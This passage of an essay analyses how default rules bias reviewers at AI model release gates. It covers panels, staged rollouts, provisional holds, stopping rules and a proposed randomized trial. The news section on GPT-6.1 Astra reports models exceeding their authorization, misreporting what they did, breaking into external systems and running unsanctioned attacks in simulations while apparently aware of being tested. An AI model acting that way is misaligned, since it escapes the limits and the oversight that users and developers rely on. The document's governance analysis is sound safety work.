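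Suppose $D = 10$, $H = 90$ and $c = 5$. On the merits, Maya should hold the model back if she thinks the chance of a serious fault is above 10%. In practice, she holds it back above 15% when the default is to proceed and above 5% when the default is to halt.

| Maya's estimate of the chance of a serious fault | Best decision on the merits | Her decision under default proceed | Her decision under default halt |
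|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Release | Release | Release |
| 7% | Release | Release | Hold |
| 12% | Hold | Release | Hold |
| 40% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The default doesn't change her decision at 3% or 40%. At 12%, she releases a model she should have held if the default is to proceed, and at 7%, she holds a model she should have released if the default is to halt. Which default is worse depends on how many models fall into each range and how bad each mistake is.

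This calculation covers only effort and blame. If Maya took the launch date as reassurance, her estimate of $p$ would fall, perhaps from 17% to 13%, and she would then stay silent under default proceed. A change in her reference point would affect how heavily she weighed $D$ against $H$.

### Two doubters on a panel of five

A panel can help because a single reviewer can object when the others don't. How much it helps depends on whether the reviewers decide independently.

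Suppose two of five reviewers have a serious doubt and the other three are happy to launch. Under default proceed, one objection stops the release, and each doubter has a 0.3 chance of objecting. Under default halt, one withheld approval stops it, and each doubter has a 0.7 chance of withholding approval. These probabilities are invented, but the 40-point gap between them is about as large as the default effect in the Afghan savings experiment.

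| How the two doubters behave | Chance that the release stops, default proceed | Chance that the release stops, default halt |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ | $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$ |
| They act together or stay silent together | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A second doubter makes the panel more likely to stop the release if the two decide independently, but adds nothing if they always act alike. They might act alike because each waits for the other to speak first, or because both answer to the same manager. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help much in that case. If all five reviewers had doubts and the default was to proceed, the chance of stopping the release would be 0.83 if they decided independently and 0.30 if they always acted alike.

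The default effect is the same in both rows of the table, 40 points, only because the two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, add up to 1. If the default influenced each doubter less, it would also affect the panel less. For example, if the doubters objected with probability 0.45 and withheld approval with probability 0.55, and decided independently, the release would stop about 70% of the time under default proceed and 80% under default halt.

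The number of objections needed to stop a release can matter as much as the default. If both doubters had to object and they decided independently, they would stop the model only 9% of the time under default proceed ($0.3^2$) and 49% of the time under default halt ($0.7^2$). A company that allowed a launch with four approvals out of five would be using default halt with two objections needed. Its panel would stop this model slightly less often than a panel under default proceed that needed only one objection.

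### Four stages in a row

A company that releases a model in stages gives its reviewers several chances to object. Suppose there are four stages, each with a default of proceeding, and the same two doubters decide independently each time. If each stage has a 0.51 chance of stopping the rollout, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.49^4 \approx 0.94.$$

This assumes that the doubters approach each stage afresh. A reviewer who let a model go to 1% of customers may find it harder to object when the company wants to expand to 10%, because colleagues will ask what has changed. If each doubter's chance of objecting falls from 0.3 at the first stage to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 at the next three, the overall chance of a stop is

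$$1 - (0.7^2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.95^2) \approx 0.77.$$

The first stage contributes 0.51 of that total, so the other three together add only 0.26. Stopping the release at a later stage would also come after some customers had received the model.

If the two doubters act together at each stage and their willingness to object falls in the same way, the total chance of an objection across the four stages is about 0.52. It could be as low as 0.30 if something lasting, such as fear of a particular manager, keeps them quiet, because if they said nothing at the first stage, they would say nothing at the other three.

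The falling numbers are an assumption. Experiments on earlier choices, such as the airline questions, gave mixed results. A staged rollout also produces new evidence, and reviewers may become more willing to object if customers start reporting unauthorized actions.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can stop a planned launch, though little is public about how objections inside the company led to the decision. OpenAI had meant to release the model in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had called off the release, and OpenAI confirmed this to Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before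 but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users accurately what it had done.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which draws on the Associated Press, attributes the halt to safety concerns "voiced by its researchers".

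These accounts don't establish how many researchers had concerns, whether anyone formally objected, or who made the final decision. The researchers may have had to interrupt a launch that was otherwise going ahead, in which case they overcame a practical default of proceeding. Or they may simply have reported the results to executives who declined to approve the model, in which case the release needed an approval that it never received.

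The evidence against the model may not have been overwhelming. "Didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a near miss, and Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain also said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. If the results were close, having a standard may have helped, because a researcher who can point to a missed standard doesn't have to prove that the model will cause harm. Thiokol's managers came to expect roughly that kind of proof from their engineers before the *Challenger* launch. But OpenAI has not made clear whether it set the exact standard before it saw the results.

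OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news came just before the company's annual developer conference (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson argues that governments should make such decisions, because companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models and a competitor could take advantage of any delay.

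Recent events had also made it riskier to say nothing. OpenAI's agents had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The company had suspended tool-use training for its most capable models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower development. Anyone who let through a model that tended to exceed its authorization could expect to be asked why. A year earlier, a researcher with the same results might have found it harder to stop the launch.

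In August, OpenAI had slowed work on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of capability in its safety policy, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the policy required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Under such a rule, a reviewer like Maya would not have to show that a model is dangerous, because her uncertainty would be a reason to wait. OpenAI concluded that the model did reach the critical level for cybersecurity, strengthened its protections, and released it on September 3, 27 days after the first of these reports, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

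On the day of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra was already public, so acting on the result might have meant withdrawing or restricting it. Jackson cites the report as evidence that released models aren't risk-free either. Status quo bias may not explain why one model stayed unreleased while another with worrying results stayed on the market. The tests were different, the released model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and withdrawing a product hurts its users.

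Cases like this also can't show how often objections succeed, because stopped launches make news and there is no record of doubts that nobody voiced. It can also be hard to tell whether an objection changed the outcome. Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*, a secondhand account based partly on the Financial Times, describes employees who questioned a planned product and a senior employee who reportedly resigned over it. OpenAI dropped the plan, but investors had also been uneasy about it.

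### How often people approve an AI agent's actions

More data exists on people who approve an AI agent's individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be set to ask permission before it runs a command on a user's computer. The command waits until the user answers, so the default is to halt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%, which Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites as evidence that many approvals are not meaningful reviews.

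Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

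So the dangerous command got through about six times in seven, even though the gate formally required approval. Once approving becomes a habit, a default of halting can work almost like a default of proceeding. Many users also remove the gate. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A release panel could do something similar by giving standing approval to all "minor updates".

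The 13.6% figure may not apply to release reviewers, for several reasons. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. They also saw many routine prompts and had no reason to expect a dangerous one. A release panel may consider only a few major models a year, and it knows that its job is to find faults. Anthropic also used the study to support replacing most permission prompts in its own product with the automated classifier, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

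The study didn't measure a default effect either. That would have required another group of testers whose commands ran unless they objected, and that group might have stopped even fewer commands. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been working faster or less carefully from the start.

Claude Code also waits for an answer when it presents a plan for approval, but users reject 39% of plans. The default therefore can't by itself explain the 97% approval rate for the other kind of prompt. Users probably pay more attention to a plan because it covers more work and appears less often, and a release decision is more like a plan in both respects. But rejecting a plan does little harm because the agent can write another, and the user may simply want a different feature, whereas an objection to a release can cost the company weeks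 of revenue.

A low rate of refusal doesn't necessarily mean that people have stopped paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes another Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the agent work without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. They had partly replaced approval in advance with supervision. Supervision works for a command that a user can interrupt or undo, but it works less well for a model whose weights are already public.

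Release decisions may become more like permission prompts if companies produce models faster. KTVU reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. A panel that reviewed a new version every week would have less time for each one and would get more used to approving them.

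### When the default may matter little

A skeptic could accept all the research on defaults and still expect them to have little effect on major AI launches. In a long review, the panel may have to meet the testers, answer questions and write a report whether or not it objects. By the end, Maya would already have done most of the work an objection requires. If that lowered her personal burden of departing from the default from 5 to 1, she would hold the model back if her estimate was above 11% under default proceed, or above 9% under default halt. The default would then change her decision only if her estimate fell between 9% and 11%. A longer deadline alone would not have this effect, because she might not use the extra time.

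The evidence may also be too strong for the default to matter, as in the table when Maya puts the chance of a fault at 40%. When a release is irreversible, a mistake does more harm, so a smaller chance of a fault justifies stopping. If $H$ rose from 90 to 490 in the earlier example, Maya would object under default proceed whenever she put the chance of a fault above 3%. When OpenAI delayed a planned open-weight model in 2025, Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

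Professional duty could have a similar effect. Someone whose job is to find faults may expect more blame for missing one than for delaying a launch, which would weaken or reverse the usual fear of acting. Thiokol's engineers objected even though launching was the practical default and an important customer was unhappy with their advice.

But a company has to give people that duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, gave Amazon 10% for having designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk. Under the policy it quotes, Amazon's testers must tell senior leaders about any result that exceeds a critical capability threshold, and the leaders make a "go/no-go" decision. The launch process also includes a review of the other results. Still, a tester with doubts about a result just below the threshold would probably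 have to volunteer them, so a default could influence whether the leaders hear of them.

### When a default of halting fails

Requiring approval can also cause unnecessary delays. Suppose that all five reviewers consider a model safe, but each has a 10% chance of missing the deadline because of illness, travel or other work. If the company needs all five approvals, the chance that the launch has to wait is

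$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

Blame could make the delays longer. If a reviewer expects to suffer for approving a faulty model but gains nothing from approving a sound one, the personal burden of signing may outweigh the entire loss from delay as she sees it. In the earlier example, this would happen if $c$ were greater than 10. Maya would then refuse every model, even one she was certain was safe.

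A company could not tolerate this for long. Its managers might chase reviewers for signatures, treat missing approvals as a formality, or replace the people who refuse. Reviewers might learn that the company expects them to sign, and the gate would gradually become like the permission prompts.

Software can prevent the simplest version of this problem, in which a model passes because nobody noticed that a test was missing. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions by looking up documents. The gate blocks a release if any test item fails a critical check, such as one for leaks of personal information. It sends the release to a human reviewer if there are lesser failures or missing evidence. If 99 of 100 test items pass and the other has no result, the system can't be released automatically. But the reviewer could still approve it out of habit,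 particularly if most of the missing results she sees turn out to be harmless.

Several signatures give little protection if the signers don't look closely. If five reviewers each had the Claude Code testers' 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous item, and checked independently, at least one would catch it 52% of the time. At the 5% rate seen late in the sessions, the figure would be 23%. Release reviewers should do much better than this, but they could do worse than the calculation suggests if they assume that one of the others has read the test results carefully.

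Letting a release proceed unless someone objects may have an advantage here, because an objection is clearly deliberate. If the release requires sign-off instead, a missing signature could mean that the reviewer has found a fault or that she is away.

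## What weakens the pull of the default?

The right remedy for a default effect depends on its cause. If reviewers keep putting off an objection, a company can require an answer or make objecting easier. If they read the launch date as advice, the company can ask for their judgment before showing them the date. The best evidence for these remedies comes from retirement saving and consumer choices, so their effect on release decisions is an inference.

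### Requiring an answer

An active decision should weaken both procrastination and omission bias, since silence no longer counts as an answer.

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied the employer mentioned earlier, a large American financial company that stopped requiring an active decision about its retirement plan. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join. After that, they got a phone number to call if they wanted to. Among people hired in the first seven months of 1997, 69% had enrolled after three months, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

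Having to choose quickly doesn't seem to have made people careless. Employees who filled in the form chose contribution rates similar to those that later employees reached after 30 months, and their choices varied slightly less once the analysis accounted for pay, age, sex and marital status. But the company switched from paper to phone at the same time, so having a form in hand may explain part of the gap. The company also made the plan more attractive that year, which would have narrowed the gap.

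Under the old system, employees who never returned the form stayed out of the plan by default. The company didn't publicize this, and only 5% failed to return the form. Carroll and colleagues think so many complied because the form came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and because human resources followed up with those who hadn't returned it. An AI company could do the same by putting each reviewer's yes or no, with reasons, in a document the reviewer already has to file, and by making someone responsible for collecting the answers.

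Carroll and colleagues also worked out when forcing a choice beats setting a default. In their model, the effort of switching varies from one period to the next, and each period at the wrong default costs $L$. A person who is free to wait switches the first time the effort falls below some cutoff. If $q$ is the chance of this in any period, and $e$ is the average effort when she does switch, her expected total loss is

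$$\phi = e + L\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The last term is the expected loss from waiting. Suppose the effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.75, and $L$ is 0.1. If she is forced to choose immediately, she loses 1 on average. Without present bias, she does better by waiting for a convenient moment. She has a 37% chance of switching in each period, and her expected loss is 0.70, so a forced choice would hurt her. If she counts the future at only 30% of its full weight, the chance of switching falls to 10% and her expected loss rises to 1.23, so a forced choice would help her.

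A single default works best for people who want roughly the same thing, while requiring an active decision works best for those who want different things and tend to procrastinate. Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that people know what is good for them, but they favor a well-chosen default where many people don't, as in choosing investments.

Requiring an active decision suits major AI launches fairly well, because the right answer differs between models and reviewers who have studied the test results should know more about a particular model than whoever wrote the default. It suits minor updates badly if nearly all of them should go ahead, because every forced answer takes effort and reviewers may start approving out of habit, like the Claude Code testers. A company could require reasoned answers for major launches and keep a default for small updates, but someone would then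 have to decide which updates are small. Asking for reasons also isn't a complete safeguard, since a busy reviewer can paste the same sentence into every form.

### Making objections cheaper

Reminding people of a decision may do little if the decision is hard. Carroll and colleagues looked at a survey about retirement saving that researchers had mailed to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their company's plan. Of the 123 who replied, and so must have been thinking about the subject, four (3.3%) joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. This is a weak test because so few of those who replied joined, but it agrees with the small effect of the extra text messages in the Afghan experiment.

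Simplifying the decision did more to weaken the default's pull. The one-box form that Beshears and colleagues tested was part of a scheme called Quick Enrollment. The scheme also had an online version, in which employees chose their own contribution rate but could accept a preselected mix of investments. Carroll and colleagues attribute the scheme's success partly to convenience and partly to separating two decisions that employees usually had to make together.

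An objection to a release also requires the reviewer to decide both whether something needs checking and whether the model should launch at all. A *provisional hold* would separate these decisions. The reviewer would write a sentence about her concern, the launch would pause for, say, three days, and someone else would investigate.

This could greatly lower the level of doubt at which she acts. In the earlier example, Maya objected under default proceed only if she thought the chance of a serious fault was above 15%. Keep the harm from releasing a faulty model at 90, and suppose that a three-day hold costs 1, asking for it is a burden of 1, and the investigation would find any serious fault. She would then ask for a hold whenever she put the chance above

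$$\frac{1+1}{1+90} \approx 2\%.$$

The remedy fails if the investigation is poor, because a three-day check that misses a fault makes people more confident in releasing the model. It could also fail if reviewers hold almost every model, because managers may then treat each hold as a formality and press for quick clearance.

A shorter form won't help a reviewer who is afraid for her job. American aviation reduces that fear by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA confidentially. The aviation regulator also generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation that she reports within ten days. A release panel can't copy this exactly, because members of a panel of five can usually guess who objected. It would have to protect reviewers after they object, for example by keeping the launch manager out of decisions about their pay, promotion and future places on the panel.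 This should weaken the fear of blame, though it can't stop colleagues from resenting a reviewer whose objection stopped a launch.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A company might try to reduce implied endorsement by explaining to reviewers why it chose the default, but research on similar disclosures gives little reason to expect this to help much. *Defaults at Work*, which reports a field experiment on standing desks, cites several studies of *nudges*, changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. In these studies, telling people that a nudge was present, how it worked or what it was for did not significantly weaken its effect. But according to the paper, nobody had tested this in a real workplace.

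Disclosure can even strengthen a default. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteering information about digital defaults made people more likely to comply with them. *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are open to such influence, describes experiments in which students' elective courses were preselected in a hypothetical scenario. The default worked better when people learned that the university administration had set it. We would expect this if people took the default as advice, since advice is more credible from a named and competent source.

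*Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* found that fruit sales were about the same whether or not customers knew the seller was trying to encourage healthy choices. This is less relevant to release gates because the seller rearranged products instead of setting a default, and it told customers its purpose but not that it had rearranged the products.

Stating plainly that the default is not advice might work better, although the default effect in the Afghan experiment was still large despite the public lottery.

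Withholding the recommendation until reviewers have formed a view looks more promising. Carroll and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Madrian and Shea that a default can influence people it doesn't apply to. After a company began enrolling some employees automatically, other employees moved their own investments towards the default fund. Inertia can't explain this, because these employees had to act to change their investments. They did not move their contribution rates towards the default rate, perhaps because people have a better idea of how much to save than of which fund to buy.

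At a release gate, each reviewer could read the test results and record a first judgment before learning the launch date, management's view or what the other reviewers think. After learning these, she could change her answer and give a reason. Management may have relevant evidence, so a change doesn't necessarily show undue influence. But if reviewers moved from "hold" to "release" in 15 of 100 cases and from "release" to "hold" in only 1, the company should look closely at their reasons.

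The procedure works only if reviewers don't know the launch date, but they will know it in a small company or after a public announcement. If the company lets reviewers revise their answers without explaining why, the procedure only delays the pressure.

### Stopping rules and their revision

A stopping rule sets in advance which result will hold back a model's release. A reviewer who applies it has less reason to fear blame, because the decision followed from the rule. In the experiments with executives and failing products, committing people to a predetermined rule reduced their bias towards continuing.

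Suppose a company has a rule against releasing any model that takes more than 2 unauthorized steps in 200 test tasks, and a new model takes 3. A manager then says the limit of 2 was always arbitrary and proposes 4. He may be right about the limit, but he is objecting to it after the model failed, when a higher limit would let his launch go ahead.

The company can allow such revisions but apply them only to models that haven't started testing. An economic model by Carroll and colleagues helps explain why this should work. If a new policy takes effect only in the next period, all its costs and benefits lie in the future, so present bias no longer distorts anyone's preference between policies. A manager who doesn't yet know which models a limit will affect is in a similar position. The company might still want to tighten a rule immediately if it discovers a new danger.

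A model can pass or fail a simple limit by chance, which adds to the pressure for exceptions. With 200 tasks and a limit of 2 failures, a model whose true failure rate is 0.5% would exceed the limit about 8% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 2% would pass about 24% of the time. A better rule would also specify what happens after a narrow miss, for instance another 1,000 tasks with a limit chosen before anyone runs them.

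Managers can also leave a rule unchanged and waive it repeatedly, as NASA's booster project did with its launch restriction before the *Challenger* accident. Or a company can replace the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Publishing every waiver and revision, with the name of the person who approved it, would discourage both, though it wouldn't prevent them.

### When the deadline passes

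Every hold needs a rule for what happens if nobody resolves it in time. This rule matters most for a provisional hold, which a reviewer places before she knows whether the model is faulty. If the hold expires, her objection delays the release by three days and may achieve nothing else.

| What a missed deadline does | Who can gain by being slow | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model | A launch team that is late in sending evidence | Stopping the clock until the evidence arrives |
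| Extends the hold | A reviewer who would rather not decide | Requiring a written reason for each extension |
| Passes the decision to a named deputy | Anyone who expects the deputy to agree with them | Choosing the deputy beforehand, from outside the launch team |

The American AI Security Act would let developers release a model if the federal review runs past its deadline. This protects them from a slow reviewer, but it makes the outcome depend on who controls the timing. If a hold lasts three days and investigators get the records they need from the launch team on the last afternoon, they have only a few hours to work. Extending the hold solves that problem but creates a queue of models waiting for release.

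If the decision-maker misses the deadline, a rule can pass the decision to a deputy instead of treating silence as an answer. The deputy may also miss her deadline, so the rule still needs a final default. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, continuing to hold the model seems the safer default, because publication is irreversible.

An unpleasant default can also push people to decide. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, requiring an active decision is mathematically the same as setting a default so far from what anyone wants that everybody leaves it at once. An extended hold is unpleasant for the launch team but may barely affect the reviewer, so it won't necessarily hurry her. A note to the board listing overdue reviews would hurry her, but too much pressure could make her approve whatever is in front of her. This is one explanation for the safety problems among drugs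 that the FDA approved just before its deadlines.

### The reversal test

The remedies so far change a gate's procedure, but people can also check their own reasoning for status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to do this and applies it to arguments against enhancing human intelligence. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse, she considers whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If she thinks it would, she should explain why the present value is better than those on either side of it. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

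A quantity can take many values, and usually only a few are *local optima*, where a small change either way makes things worse. So without a special reason, it would be surprising if the current value were one of them.

Suppose a model is available to 10% of a company's customers, and Maya opposes a proposal to expand access to 20%. The reversal test is to ask whether she would want to cut access to 5%. If she would, she isn't merely attached to the status quo, because she thinks the model is already too widely available. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why 10% is better than both 5% and 20%.

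Maya may well have a good reason to stay at 10%. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of changing, or the risk of a bad result, can justify staying put. Maya could say that 10% of customers produce enough activity to reveal a rare fault within a month, while 20% would double the harm done before anyone found it. Cutting access to 5% would take a useful product from people who had started to rely on it. But if her only reason is that 10% has gone well so far, she hasn't explained why 20% would go badly.

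Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*, which separates two meanings of the status quo that matter at a release gate. The status quo can be the current value of the quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose a long outage is about to cut access from 10% of customers to 5%. The company can keep it at 10% by opening a second data center, and Maya agrees it should. Months later the outage is about to end, and access will rise to 20% unless someone closes the second data center.

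If Maya wouldn't close it, she is content with 20% when it happens by itself, which is a reason to accept the original proposal. If she would close it, she still prefers 10% after the default has changed. Her judgment already includes the costs and risks of moving to 20%, so she can't count them again as a separate excuse.

The tests only work for a quantity that can go up or down, so they don't work before the first launch, when nobody outside the company has access to the model and access can't be reduced. Maya could instead imagine that the model had been public for a month. If she would want to withdraw it, she should hesitate to release it. If she wouldn't, she should ask why launching it is worse than leaving it in place. One good reason is that withdrawing a product disrupts its users, while delaying a launch mostly doesn't.

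The main objection is that preferring the status quo may be reasonable in itself. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that this preference is sometimes fully rational, and discusses the view that people may reasonably favor existing valuable things over equally good replacements. If so, someone could fail the reversal test without making a mistake. The objection seems more persuasive for an old building or a friendship than for a customer limit of 10%, but it could apply to a release that would displace an established profession or way of teaching.

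Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. A staged rollout shows one limit. The test treats the present value as a likely accident, but a company may have chosen 10% after careful calculation. Maya can then point to the calculation, and the question becomes whether it still holds. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, such as expanding from 10% to everyone.

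### Measuring a company's own default effect

A company could measure how strongly defaults affect its reviewers by running a randomized trial on low-stakes reviews, such as those of small updates to tools that only its staff use and that it can reverse within minutes. Software would randomly assign each update to default proceed or default halt, and one reviewer would see the same kind of evidence, deadline and form under either rule. She would know which rule applied and that it had been assigned at random.

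The company first has to decide how small an effect it wants to detect. Suppose it expects objections to 5% of updates under one default and 10% under the other. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews it needs under each default is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.05(0.95)+0.10(0.90)\,]}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 432,$$

or 864 in total. The table shows an invented result.

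| Reviewer's response by the deadline | Default proceed | Default halt |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 345 (80%) | 324 (75%) |
| Objected | 22 (5%) | 43 (10%) |
| No answer | 65 (15%) | 65 (15%) |
| **Updates that went ahead** | **410 (95%)** | **324 (75%)** |

The objection rates differ by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 8. The shares of updates that went ahead differ by 20 points, of which 15 come from the different treatment of unanswered reviews and 5 from a change in what reviewers actively decided. To shrink the 15-point part, the company needs more reviewers or a way to make them answer. To shrink the 5-point part, it could try provisional holds or have reviewers make a first judgment without seeing the launch date.

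Under default halt, a reviewer with a doubt can stop an update by not responding, so the objection rate may leave out doubts behind some of the 65 unanswered reviews. The company could ask each of those reviewers the next day whether she had a concern or hadn't finished reading. Their answers would be less reliable than recorded objections, but they would show whether the 5-point difference was too low.

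Reviewers might also lose track of the rule if it changed with every update. The company could instead draw one rule for each reviewer each week. Each update would then add less information, because a reviewer's answers within a week tend to be similar. If each reviewer handles 9 updates a week and the correlation between answers in the same week is 0.05, the sample has to grow by a factor of $1 + 8 \times 0.05 = 1.4$, to about 1,210 updates. Sixteen reviewers could review these in nine weeks.

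The trial wouldn't show how strongly a default affects major releases. Stopping a small internal tool annoys a few colleagues, but stopping a flagship model may cost the company weeks of revenue. At a major launch, fear of blame could strengthen the default effect, while closer study of the evidence could weaken it. A panel also behaves differently from one person. The company couldn't simply repeat the trial on major releases, because at six a year, collecting 864 would take 144 years. It also shouldn't choose at random whether a model that might be dangerous will be released if no one responds.

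To find out which default led to better decisions, the company would need outside reviewers to judge a sample of the updates without knowing which default had applied. The company could also compare the size of the default effect for the least and most important updates in the trial. If the effect grew with the stakes, that would be a reason to worry about major launches, though their stakes would still be much higher than any the trial had tested.
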